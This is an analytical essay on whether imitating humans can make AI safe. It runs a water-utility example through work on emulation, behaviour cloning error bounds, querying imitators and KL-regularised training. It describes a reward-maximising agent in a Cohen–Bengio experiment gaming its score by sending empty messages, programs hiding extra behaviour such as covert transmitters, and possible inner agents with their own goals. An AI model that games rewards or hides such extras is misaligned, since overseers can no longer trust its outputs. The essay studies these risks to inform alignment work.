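The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject describing parts in mental terms. In 2003 they named this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They hold that the rules for using "decides" tie it to what living people and animals do, so "the brain decides" is senseless rather than false, much like "the chess player's elbow won the game."

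Dennett answers, in a passage Figdor quotes, that brain parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these abilities. According to Balderas Rosas, Bennett and Hacker reply that a word can be extended by analogy, but they don't see how even a weakened belief could belong to a brain, because we find out what people believe from what they say and do, and a brain doesn't say or do anything of that sort. Balderas Rosas accepts this but thinks Dennett can escape the objection, since his homunculi are only provisional labels.

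Figdor thinks Dennett conceded too much. By insisting that words like "remembers" change meaning whenever they apply to a part, he made his theory immune to evidence, because he can dismiss any case of a part remembering as not real remembering. "Rotates" means the same for a ballerina and a planet, and Figdor would let research determine whether "remembers" means the same for a person and a group of neurons.

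An imitation of Ada is an odd case for this debate because it is not a part of her, and it can produce the verbal behaviour that her brain alone cannot. If it writes as she does, it passes one of Bennett and Hacker's tests better than her brain does, although it is not a living human being. But as with Keil's objection, the company does not need to settle whether the network really "approves" of anything.

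### Dennett changes his mind

Dennett himself came to doubt part of the scheme. His early view, according to *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018), was that the series of ever simpler homunculi ends at neurons. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett still thought the method was on the right track but regretted having pictured the brain as a bureaucracy. He wrote that neurons "play more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than the obedient clerks" he had imagined.

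Biologists had found that neurons do more than fire or not fire in response to their inputs, as simple switches would. Neurons also pass signals through direct physical links, release chemicals that affect whole circuits at once, and send one another genetic messages that can change a cell that has not been active. Some neurons seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. Dennett still required the analysis to end in something mindless, but he moved the end point down to proteins and other machinery inside the neuron.

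Gessell and De Brigard think this small change could cause a large problem. A psychologist who starts from memory as a whole might divide it into a part that stores experiences and a part that retrieves them. A biologist who starts from neurons might find a network that predicts some property that appears nowhere in the psychologist's diagram. Both descriptions could be accurate even if no part in one matched a part in the other. Gessell and De Brigard raise this as a possibility but do not show that it is the usual case. The gating model suggests that the two approaches can sometimes identify the same parts, at least for a small laboratory task.

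The possibility matters at least as much for artificial networks. Training does not depend on how a network's designers would divide up the job. They can label a box in a diagram "Ada's judgement", but that does not mean that anything in the network does what Ada does when she judges.

### Names for unfinished work

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis, such as a diagram of boxes, is only a sketch of a mechanism because it leaves out the physical parts that carry out the simpler jobs. It becomes a full explanation when someone fills in those parts. Piccinini's short summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, describes such analyses as "elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they omit part of the mechanism.

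Others think this undervalues psychology. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that a psychological explanation can work even when nobody knows anything about the neurons underneath. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, a more recent reply, suggests that the disagreement may really be about whether what a task is depends on the mechanism that performs it. The example of the book-sorting machine supports Barrett, because someone who knows the machine's procedure understands how it sorts, whether its parts are brass or silicon.

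In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls a word that stands in for a missing description of what a part does a "filler term". His examples include "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit". Verbruggen and colleagues criticized the use of "inhibit" in studies of self-control. A filler term does no harm unless people forget that it marks a gap. They then believe they understand something they have only named, which hinders progress. "Human judgement" is a filler term when used as a label on a network.

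A model can leave such a gap even when its predictions are superb. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. Their term for the current that sodium carries across the cell membrane is

$$I_{\text{Na}} = G_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V - V_{\text{Na}})$$

G_Na is the greatest ease with which sodium can cross, and the bracket measures how strongly the voltage drives it. Both m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively suggested that sodium could cross where three particles had moved into place, each with probability m, and a fourth was not blocking the way, which had probability h. If m is 0.9 and h is 0.5, sodium can cross at about 36 per cent of the sites.

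The equations earned a Nobel Prize, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, because very different equations would probably have predicted the pulse equally well. Biologists explained the pulse only later, when they isolated the protein channels that let sodium through. Similarly, a network's fit to Ada's verdicts is evidence about which verdicts it will give on similar plans, but very weak evidence that it weighs the considerations Ada weighs.

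Craver cares about the difference because someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen if conditions changed, which someone who knows only the pattern often can't do. He illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, and three of the seven chimpanzees learned to avoid it. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything. The successful chimpanzees still inserted the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They seem to have learned a rule about which end to use without learning anything about traps, and nobody could have told this from their success with the original tube.

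### Relying on a part without explaining it

An engineer can still use parts that nobody can explain. Sailors steered by the compass for centuries without knowing why the needle points north. Saying that it had a "north-seeking power" would have explained no more than Molière's dormitive virtue. But the sailors could check the needle against the Pole Star on clear nights and against coastlines whose position they knew, so they had good reason to trust it in fog.

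An explanation therefore fails if it relies on an unexplained part, but a machine with such a part can still be safe if people have learned in some other way that the part works under the conditions in which they use it. Evidence from other conditions may not be enough. Compasses had worked well on wooden ships for centuries, but when shipbuilders turned to iron hulls in the nineteenth century, the magnetism of the hull pulled the needle off course. A sailor who knew only that record, and had no theory of magnetism, had no reason to suspect the hull.

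Even under constant conditions, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a part fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely, we are left with

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

If the developers hold back 300 of Ada's verdicts and the model predicts every one, its error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, it could be wrong about up to 10,000 of a million plans. This calculation also assumes that the million plans are of the same kind as the 300. They may not be, because the planner's search will tend to find plans that the model scores too highly.

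### A pilot and two copies

An airline pilot may have flown 12,000 hours without an accident, yet nobody can explain how her brain lands a plane in a crosswind. By the same arithmetic, if we treat each hour as a separate trial, her own record shows only that her accident rate is below about one in 4,000 hours, which would be a terrible rate for an airline.

The airline trusts her because it has other evidence. She has passed examinations and medical checks, and instructors have watched her handle engine failures in a simulator. The record of many other pilots is also evidence about her, because she has the same kind of body and brain as they do and has had similar training. If pilots in general make more mistakes after sleeping too little, she probably does too.

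Suppose the airline replaces her with a brain emulation, a computer simulation of her brain detailed enough to behave as the brain would. If the copy is accurate, nearly all of this evidence applies to it too, including the evidence from other pilots, because the same process is running on different hardware. The airline has to find out whether the copy is accurate, but it can approach that without judging anyone's flying. For example, a technician who knows nothing about flying could compare simulated neurons with living ones.

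That comparison is hard because someone has to know which details to copy. A simulation that treated neurons as switches would leave out the chemical and genetic signals that Gessell and De Brigard list, and nobody knows how much those signals matter for landing a plane. Her record also predicts the emulation's performance only under conditions like hers, which a simulated brain with no body, running at many times normal speed, doesn't share.

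The third candidate is a network trained on recordings of her flights, with the instrument readings as situations and her movements of the controls as actions. The developers have copied what she did but not the process that led her to do it. Her record is therefore evidence about the network only in situations close to those in which somebody has compared its choices with hers. If birds knocked out both engines just after take-off, which never happened in the recordings, two networks that matched her on every recorded flight could still do completely different things. Other pilots' records are little help either, since they applied to her because she shares those pilots' biology, and the network does not.

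With enough varied recordings, a network might come to reproduce her way of thinking as well as her movements, since that could be an efficient way to predict those movements. But good predictions alone would not show that this had happened inside the network, as Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out about their equations.

The network can still have a record of its own. The airline could test it in thousands of simulated emergencies, or run it silently on real flights and compare its choices with those of the human pilot. After enough of this, people might rely on it as sailors relied on the compass. But they would then trust it because of its test results. Modelling the network on a good pilot would give them a reason to expect good results, but they would still need the tests.

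### Four questions for an imitation proposal

Figdor, Searle, Craver and the others wrote about how to explain minds, and none of them was proposing a test for safe AI. The application to imitation proposals is new here, and their authority does not extend to it. It consists of four questions to ask about any part that a proposal relies on:

1. Is the needed property simply assumed of the part? A proposal may call its network "a model of a careful engineer" and go on to treat carefulness as something the network has. The label is then a filler term, and the gap it marks is still open.
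2. Is the part's task easier than the whole task? Figdor shows that it need not be for an explanation to succeed. But an easier task is progress in itself, as when a person who cannot do a backflip judges whether a robot has done one. If the task is just as hard, everything depends on the evidence that the part can do it.
3. Does the chain of delegation end? A part may pass its hardest questions to another part, which passes them on again. Somewhere a part has to answer without passing the question on, and the first two questions then apply to that part.
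4. Is there an independent check? This means evidence that the part has the property, obtained without assuming that it does. The Pole Star provided one for the compass. Asking the model of Ada whether it is a good model of Ada would not.

One bad answer is not enough to reject a proposal. The human pilot does poorly on the second question because flying the plane is the whole task, but the airline has good independent evidence that she can do it. A proposal has merely relocated the problem if it assumes the property, gives the part a task as hard as the original, and has no way to check the result. For the model of Ada, the answer to the fourth question is yes for ordinary plans and mostly no for unfamiliar ones.

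## What a copy inherits and what an approximate copy loses

The case for imitation is strongest for a copy as exact as the emulated pilot, and even a severe critic accepts it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objected to Paul Christiano's plan for building a capable system out of many imitated humans, and included Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky doubted that the plan could work but conceded its central idea, that an imitation whose behaviour matches a person's in every situation has the same alignment properties as that person. Anyone who would trust Christiano with enormous power has the same reason to trust a perfect copy of him.

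### A program with something extra

Exact imitation avoids a problem that Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program and reward the AI according to whether it solves the cube and in how many moves. One program might solve the cube very well and also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. It would still get a full score, because the developers test only how well it solves the cube.

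Here X is solving the cube, which is easy to test. The developers want a program made for X and nothing else, but the possible extras are endless, so nobody can write a test that rules them all out. A careful team therefore has another research problem to solve first, which a careless team can skip by just rewarding X. Yudkowsky guesses that difficulties of this kind would add about two years to a careful project.

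An exact copy of an honest programmer doesn't need such a test. She would write a cube solver without a hidden transmitter, so her copy would too, but it would also make her mistakes.

Yudkowsky argues that such a copy would be hard to get, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. Building a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but they need pencil and paper to imitate one. A system that could learn a perfect copy of a person would therefore have to be more capable than that person, and its designers would need a reason to trust it. Yudkowsky concludes that the plan works only for someone who already has an aligned superintelligence. If so, learning an exact copy moves the alignment problem from the copy to the system that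 learns it.

### Uploading as an existence proof

A brain scanner would not need to be clever. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth imagines someone scanning their own brain and running the result as a faster emulation. The emulation could do more than the original and would still care about the same things, such as protecting the same family. Wyeth takes this as proof that a more capable agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, and suspects that it is essentially the only example. That suspicion breaks down into four claims:

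| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading is sufficient | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | Near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. |
| Uploading is necessary | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter aligned agent that does not contain an emulation. | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned one that is not an emulation. |

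Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency and thinks strong sufficiency holds for some people but not everyone. The necessity claims have less support. Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against them and relies mainly on the failure of many able people to find another convincing plan. Friends and parents seem to be counterexamples, since they care about people they cannot emulate. Wyeth replies that close friends do simulate each other in some detail, but that falls far short of emulation, so friendship still seems to count against the strong necessity claim.

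The sufficiency claims face a different difficulty because a copy is exact only at the moment of copying. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what she now wants, and its near-perfect alignment with her would probably decay into caring about her at least a little. An emulation running a hundred times faster than its original would live through a century while she lived one year. Wyeth excludes emulations that someone tortures, or runs so fast and in such isolation that they go insane.

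The existence proof shows only that the target exists, not that training on a person's behaviour would hit it. Wyeth expects that, with very large neural networks, such training would miss it by default.

### Three ways to be slightly wrong

Everything then depends on how quickly alignment fades as the copy gets worse, and Yudkowsky answers that this depends on what "slightly worse" means.

A copy whose outputs differ very little from the person's still gives almost no protection if something intelligent chooses the differences. A plan could match 3,999 of Ada's 4,000 valve settings, but the valve it sets differently might supply the hospital.

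Another copy might behave exactly as the person would with an IQ five points lower. Such a copy of Christiano would write a slower cube solver but would not hide a transmitter in it. Yudkowsky would consider this copy fairly safe if its designers somehow knew that the lower IQ was the only difference.

A third copy might be one that human judges cannot tell from a person. Yudkowsky thinks this copy loses the guarantee completely, because it could contain anything extra that the judges would fail to notice.

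Christiano largely agreed. He called perfect imitation implausible and wrote that his scheme did not rely on it to solve X-and-only-X. The scheme relied instead on informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, a more capable system examines a weaker one's reasoning for signs that an action has a bad hidden purpose. Reliability means techniques for finding or ruling out the situations in which a system would behave worst. He hoped that with both in place, imitators could "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous. He added that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the approach was doomed.

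This reply changes the proposal, which now relies on the copy for ordinary competence and decency but needs some other guarantee against rare disasters.

### One harmful act in a thousand

A small calculation shows why closeness alone does not provide that guarantee. Let h(a) be the probability that Ada takes action a in some situation, and m(a) the probability that her imitator does. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

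$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_a h(a)\,\ln\frac{h(a)}{m(a)}$$

In behaviour cloning, this is also the average penalty the imitator incurs beyond what a perfect copy would. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Now suppose the imitator does what Ada would do with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ does something harmful that she would never do. For everything Ada might do, m(a) is (1 − δ)h(a), so every ratio in the sum is 1/(1 − δ) and the total is

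$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)=-\ln(1-\delta)$$

If δ is 0.001, the imitator commits one harmful act in every 1,000 decisions on average, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is 63 per cent. The divergence is only about 0.001 nats, a gap most developers would be very happy with. A policy that gives the driver's correct turn a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11, about a hundred times as much.

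The formula weights each action by how often Ada takes it, so the harmful action, which she never takes, has a weight of zero. The penalty reflects only the small amount of probability missing from her usual actions. An imitator that gave the same probability to a harmless action she never takes, such as wishing people a good morning, would get the same score.

A close enough imitation does still limit the danger. Suppose K is the total divergence over a whole run of decisions, and consider any outcome that Ada's own conduct would never bring about. The imitator's chance of causing it is at most

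$$1-e^{-K}$$

In the example, K is about 1 nat across 1,000 decisions, which gives the 63 per cent chance. To bring the chance down to one in a million, K would have to be about a millionth of a nat in total, or a billionth per decision. A good enough copy of a safe person is therefore safe, but "good enough" can mean something far stricter than a low training loss suggests.

Swapping h and m in the formula gives KL(m‖h), which treats the harmful act very differently because it weights each action by how often the imitator takes it. It is infinite if the imitator ever does something Ada never would. Developers would much rather control this quantity, but to compute it they would need to know how likely Ada would have been to do each thing the imitator did, and a record of her behaviour does not contain that information.

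### How mistakes build up

In the calculation, the imitator had the same chance of a harmful act at every decision. In practice, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose the water company drops the planner and has a network run the pumps as Ada would, making one decision a minute for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. One mistake could leave a reservoir lower than Ada ever let it fall, and the network would be more likely to make another in that unfamiliar situation.

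Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell gave the classic bound on this effect in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is π*, the imitator's is π̂, T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the imitator errs in situations the expert would have met. The T² arises because the imitator has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T later steps.

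With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, T²ε is 1,000. The total cost of a 1,000-step run cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time on Ada's own record.

The worst case can occur in practice, although real performance may be much better. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous one, then has to continue from its own output. It is like stringing alternate black and white beads by looking only at the last bead. One slip makes every later bead the wrong colour until a second slip corrects the pattern. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 mistakes in a run of 1,000.

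Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The imitator runs, the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add her answers to the training data and train the imitator again. After several rounds, the data covers the situations that the imitator's mistakes lead to. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

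The bound also improves, to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the imitator itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Ada could always undo a bad pump decision at a cost of no more than 5, the bound would be about 5 instead of 1,000. But if a bad decision could burst the main pipe, u might be as large as T, and the bound would be as useless as before. Interactive correction therefore helps least with mistakes that nobody can undo, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

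DAgger also uses a lot of the expert's time. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls its practice of having the expert label every situation the imitator visits effective but inefficient. Methods developed since DAgger query the expert only in some situations, for example when a second network predicts that the imitator is about to act unsafely or when the situation looks unfamiliar.

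### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the T², which researchers had for years taken as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning, comes from how earlier work measured errors. Counting wrong actions one at a time loses information. Minimising the logarithmic penalty, as developers already do for language models, means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable as wholes, so it controls the total divergence K over a run.

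For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall in reward is then at most about

$$R\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

R is the greatest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. The formula does not include the length of the run. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is roughly 0.14 per cent of R, ignoring a constant factor, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, and found that performance did not worsen as tasks got longer.

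This is good news for imitation, but the guarantee against accumulating errors depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. For Ada, that means some setting of the network's numbers would reproduce her judgement perfectly, and training only has to find it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even when some candidate approximates the expert well, training step by step can settle on a worse one, and the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the run. They prove that every method that adds up a penalty for each step has this problem, including interactive methods. Another kind of method avoids it in principle but takes far too much computation to be practical.

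*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this with experiments on imitators that saw less of the situation than their expert did. Behaviour cloning got markedly worse on longer tasks, and DAgger's performance fell somewhat less, which suggests that the mismatch between imitator and expert matters more than a shortage of data. Ada's imitator would also have less information than its expert if she sometimes refuses a plan because a pump sounds wrong and the record contains no sound.

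Whether actions are continuous or discrete also matters. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that can take any value, such as the angle of a valve. They proved that a simple, smooth imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that recovers from disturbances on its own. More complex imitators that commit to several actions at once can avoid this growth, and so can simple ones if the demonstrations are varied enough. The theorem does not apply to words or yes-or-no verdicts, which are discrete choices.

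### An imitator that asks

All of these results bound average cost, and most of them need a task that starts afresh, as when a driver gets a new car after every crash. A city has one water supply. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. Applied to Ada, it would work like this:

1. The system starts with a list of possible models of Ada and a weight for each. Whenever she makes a decision, the models that thought it likely gain weight and the others lose it.
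2. Before each action, the system picks out the models with the most weight. A number α, chosen by the designers, controls how many it keeps.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
4. It acts with those probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remainder as its chance of asking Ada.

Suppose only two models remain, and one gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6. The system uses the lower value for each action, so it approves with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.1. It asks Ada with the remaining probability of 0.3, which comes from the disagreement between the models.

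If the true model of Ada is among those the system keeps, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an act is no higher than hers. An act she would never commit therefore has zero probability whenever the system acts alone, which rules out the imitator that did harm once in 1,000 decisions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, that probability is at least 99 per cent. They also prove that events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

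The price is that the questions never stop for good. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum is finite, questions must become rarer over time. But with two possible actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is too large to be a useful guide to how many questions to expect.

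The paper gives a more encouraging example, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

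The guarantee still assumes realizability, which here meant that one of the half-million models was exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, because any computational model of a person will differ from them somewhere. If every model on the list shares the same mistake about Ada, their predictions will match and the system will not query her.

### Giving the imitator something to maximise

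Developers rarely leave an imitator to run by itself. They usually train a language model to predict human text and then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard objective and its solution. The new policy π maximises the average reward R minus β times KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the predictor and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

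$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies the predictor's probability for each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose π₀ is the imitator that does something harmful once in 1,000 decisions, and that the harmful act earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. If π₀ were Ada herself, the probability of harm would start at zero, and multiplying it by this factor would leave it at zero.

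In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that this weakness is general. An agent can stay close to a close imitation of a person without staying close to the person. Training makes KL(human‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖human) can still be infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, one that considers every program that could have produced the record and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might describe Ada perfectly, and another might be identical except for an added clause, "but once the river has frozen on a Sunday, do whatever earns the most reward." If no such Sunday is in the record, both programs have predicted every decision equally well, so the data cannot distinguish them. Each extra bit of length only halves a program's weight, so if the clause takes 30 bits,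 the longer program has about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the frozen Sunday and then maximises reward incurs a total penalty of at most about 21 nats, however long it continues.

Although more data rules out clauses about events that have already happened, it barely helps, because a simple, unprecedented event is nearly always still to come. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

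The researchers then looked for the effect in a real language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher, the original Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies. The scoring program rated those replies as neutral, so each one reliably earned half the maximum score. Switching to silence used up most of the divergence limit, but staying silent added almost no further divergence.

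A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's about 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's about 89 per cent of the time.

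The experiment is small, and silence is not a catastrophe. It also left part of the theory untested, since the theorem relies on policies that earn nearly the maximum reward being simple to describe because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. But the agent did find a simple kind of behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out, and kept doing it.

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as that imitator keeps the true model, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent close to the imitator must be at least as close to the person. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when they wrote, and they warn against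 relying on a handful of networks as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

The result limits what we can conclude from Cohen and Hutter's argument that systems that only imitate are probably safe. An imitator running by itself rarely acts harmfully, but an optimiser will search for those rare harmful acts if they raise its score. The water company's planner is such an optimiser, because it searches for plans that the model of Ada will approve.

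### Telling values from mistakes

The company could try to avoid the problem by working out what Ada wants and having the planner pursue that. Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep the difficulty goes. They describe a person as a reward function R, which stands for what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and blunders. What anyone can observe is only the combination, p(R). Suppose Ada always refuses plans that let the reservoirs run low. Her behaviour fits at least four descriptions:

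- She wants full reservoirs and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants empty reservoirs and always picks the worst way to get them.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- She wants only to perform, in each situation, the exact action that she does perform.

Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and even then all four descriptions fit.

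Choosing the simplest description does not pick out the sensible one. The second description is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about equally simple. The third and fourth need little more than a statement of her behaviour, which every correct description has to imply anyway. The sensible description is probably more complicated than these, because it must specify all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference. The argument that the sensible description is more complicated is informal, but the second description is enough to show that simplicity can't settle the choice.

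People judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A machine would need similar assumptions to judge people's motives.

The problem is serious for any system meant to pursue Ada's goals better than she does. A planner that settled on the second description would use its skill to empty the reservoirs. An imitator avoids the problem because it only has to predict decisions, and all four descriptions predict the same ones. Copying what people do therefore has an advantage over working out what they value, even if the copy is imperfect.

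The advantage shrinks when the designers want an improved Ada, without her slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks an action from some noise distribution. Learning the correct behaviour from a fixed set of recorded runs can require a number of runs that grows like (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in a run. If the expert slips on 1 per cent of steps and a run has 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000. If the learner can instead ask the expert about situations it reaches itself, the number grows only as a power of H.

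This method can separate slips from intentions if the learner knows the pattern of noise, or if the expert always intends the same action in a given situation and slips are not too common or too concentrated on one wrong action. These assumptions are reasonable for slips like pressing the wrong key. But if Ada consistently underestimates the risk of drought, the learner can't tell her error from a preference and will copy it, however many times it queries her.

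### What the company would have to check

The task of Ada's model is easier than the original problem because the model does not have to separate her values from her mistakes or define every possible hidden extra. But these advantages depend on how the model approximates her. The company needs the network's remaining errors to resemble those of a slightly duller Ada, and the training penalty does not favour such errors over harmful ones of the same size. The proposal still assumes that the model will be as careful as Ada with unfamiliar plans.

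The chain of delegation ends at the network, which produces an answer to every question, however strange. If the network referred cases to Ada when it was uncertain, her own judgement would decide the hardest ones. That would be a large improvement, but it would work only if the network could detect when it was uncertain.

The company can check the network independently by comparing its verdicts with new ones from Ada. To be reasonably confident of an error rate below one in a million, it would need about three million verdicts in a row without a disagreement. At one verdict a minute for eight hours each working day, Ada would need about 25 years. Even then, the test would not cover the unfamiliar plans that the planner's search tends to find.

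Ada could instead review only the planner's final choice, which might take her an hour. She would catch any fault she can recognise, but not one that both she and an accurate model of her would miss. A planner that has searched millions of plans for one she would approve may well have found a plan with such a fault.

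## Whether predicting a human creates another agent inside the predictor

A network could predict Ada very well by means that have little to do with how she thinks. It might contain an inner agent, a goal-directed process whose aims differ from hers. The reassuring story about the water company's planner holds only if no such agent is steering the answers. We can't confirm this from Ada's past verdicts, because a network with an inner agent could match every one of them.

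### Why predicting a person can be harder than being one

Behaviour cloning penalises a network for giving a low probability to what a person did. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what a person did can be much harder than doing it. One of his examples is text that gives a hash and then the input that produced it.

Suppose a newspaper columnist picks six letters at random every week, runs them through a hash function, and prints the resulting code followed by the letters. A hash function turns any text into a jumble of characters. It is quick to compute, but a good one is very hard to reverse except by guessing. The columnist can produce the code in a fraction of a second. A reader who has seen only the code has to search for the letters among 26⁶ possibilities, about 309 million, and will try half of them on average. At a million guesses a second,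 that takes about two and a half minutes. With twelve letters, it would take about 1,500 years.

Training puts the network in the reader's position. Unless it can break the code, the best it can do is give each letter a probability of 1/26, for a loss of about 20 nats per column. Breaking the code would reduce the loss on those letters to zero, so training rewards any progress towards doing so, even though the columnist cannot break the code either.

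The network could write good columns the way the columnist does, by privately choosing six letters, scrambling them and printing the result. But training discourages this because the network's letters would almost never match the columnist's, so it would put nearly all its probability on the wrong code and receive an enormous penalty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a network trained to predict will instead print a random code followed by unrelated text. It therefore fails at the columnist's task even though its developers scored it on a harder one.

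Yudkowsky also gives examples closer to ordinary writing. Someone asked to make up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out what that will be. A rapper may spend an hour on a verse that the network has to predict with a limited number of steps for each word. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, the network would have to predict how the experiment turned out. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing limits an ideal predictor's skill to the human level.

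In a reply, Jan Kulveit accepted that conclusion but not the comparison behind it. Brains also make predictions, for example about the signals that will arrive from the eyes, and doing that perfectly would also take unlimited intelligence. We can therefore infer little from the difficulty of a task about what a system with limited resources will learn from attempting it. For example, trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't show that a person has a godlike mind.

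Kulveit also distinguished a person's systematic errors from random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, while a random error is rarely worth the effort to predict. If Ada always forgets that the north pump loses pressure in a frost, a network that ignores the frost's effect on the pump will predict her mistake without any special insight into her.

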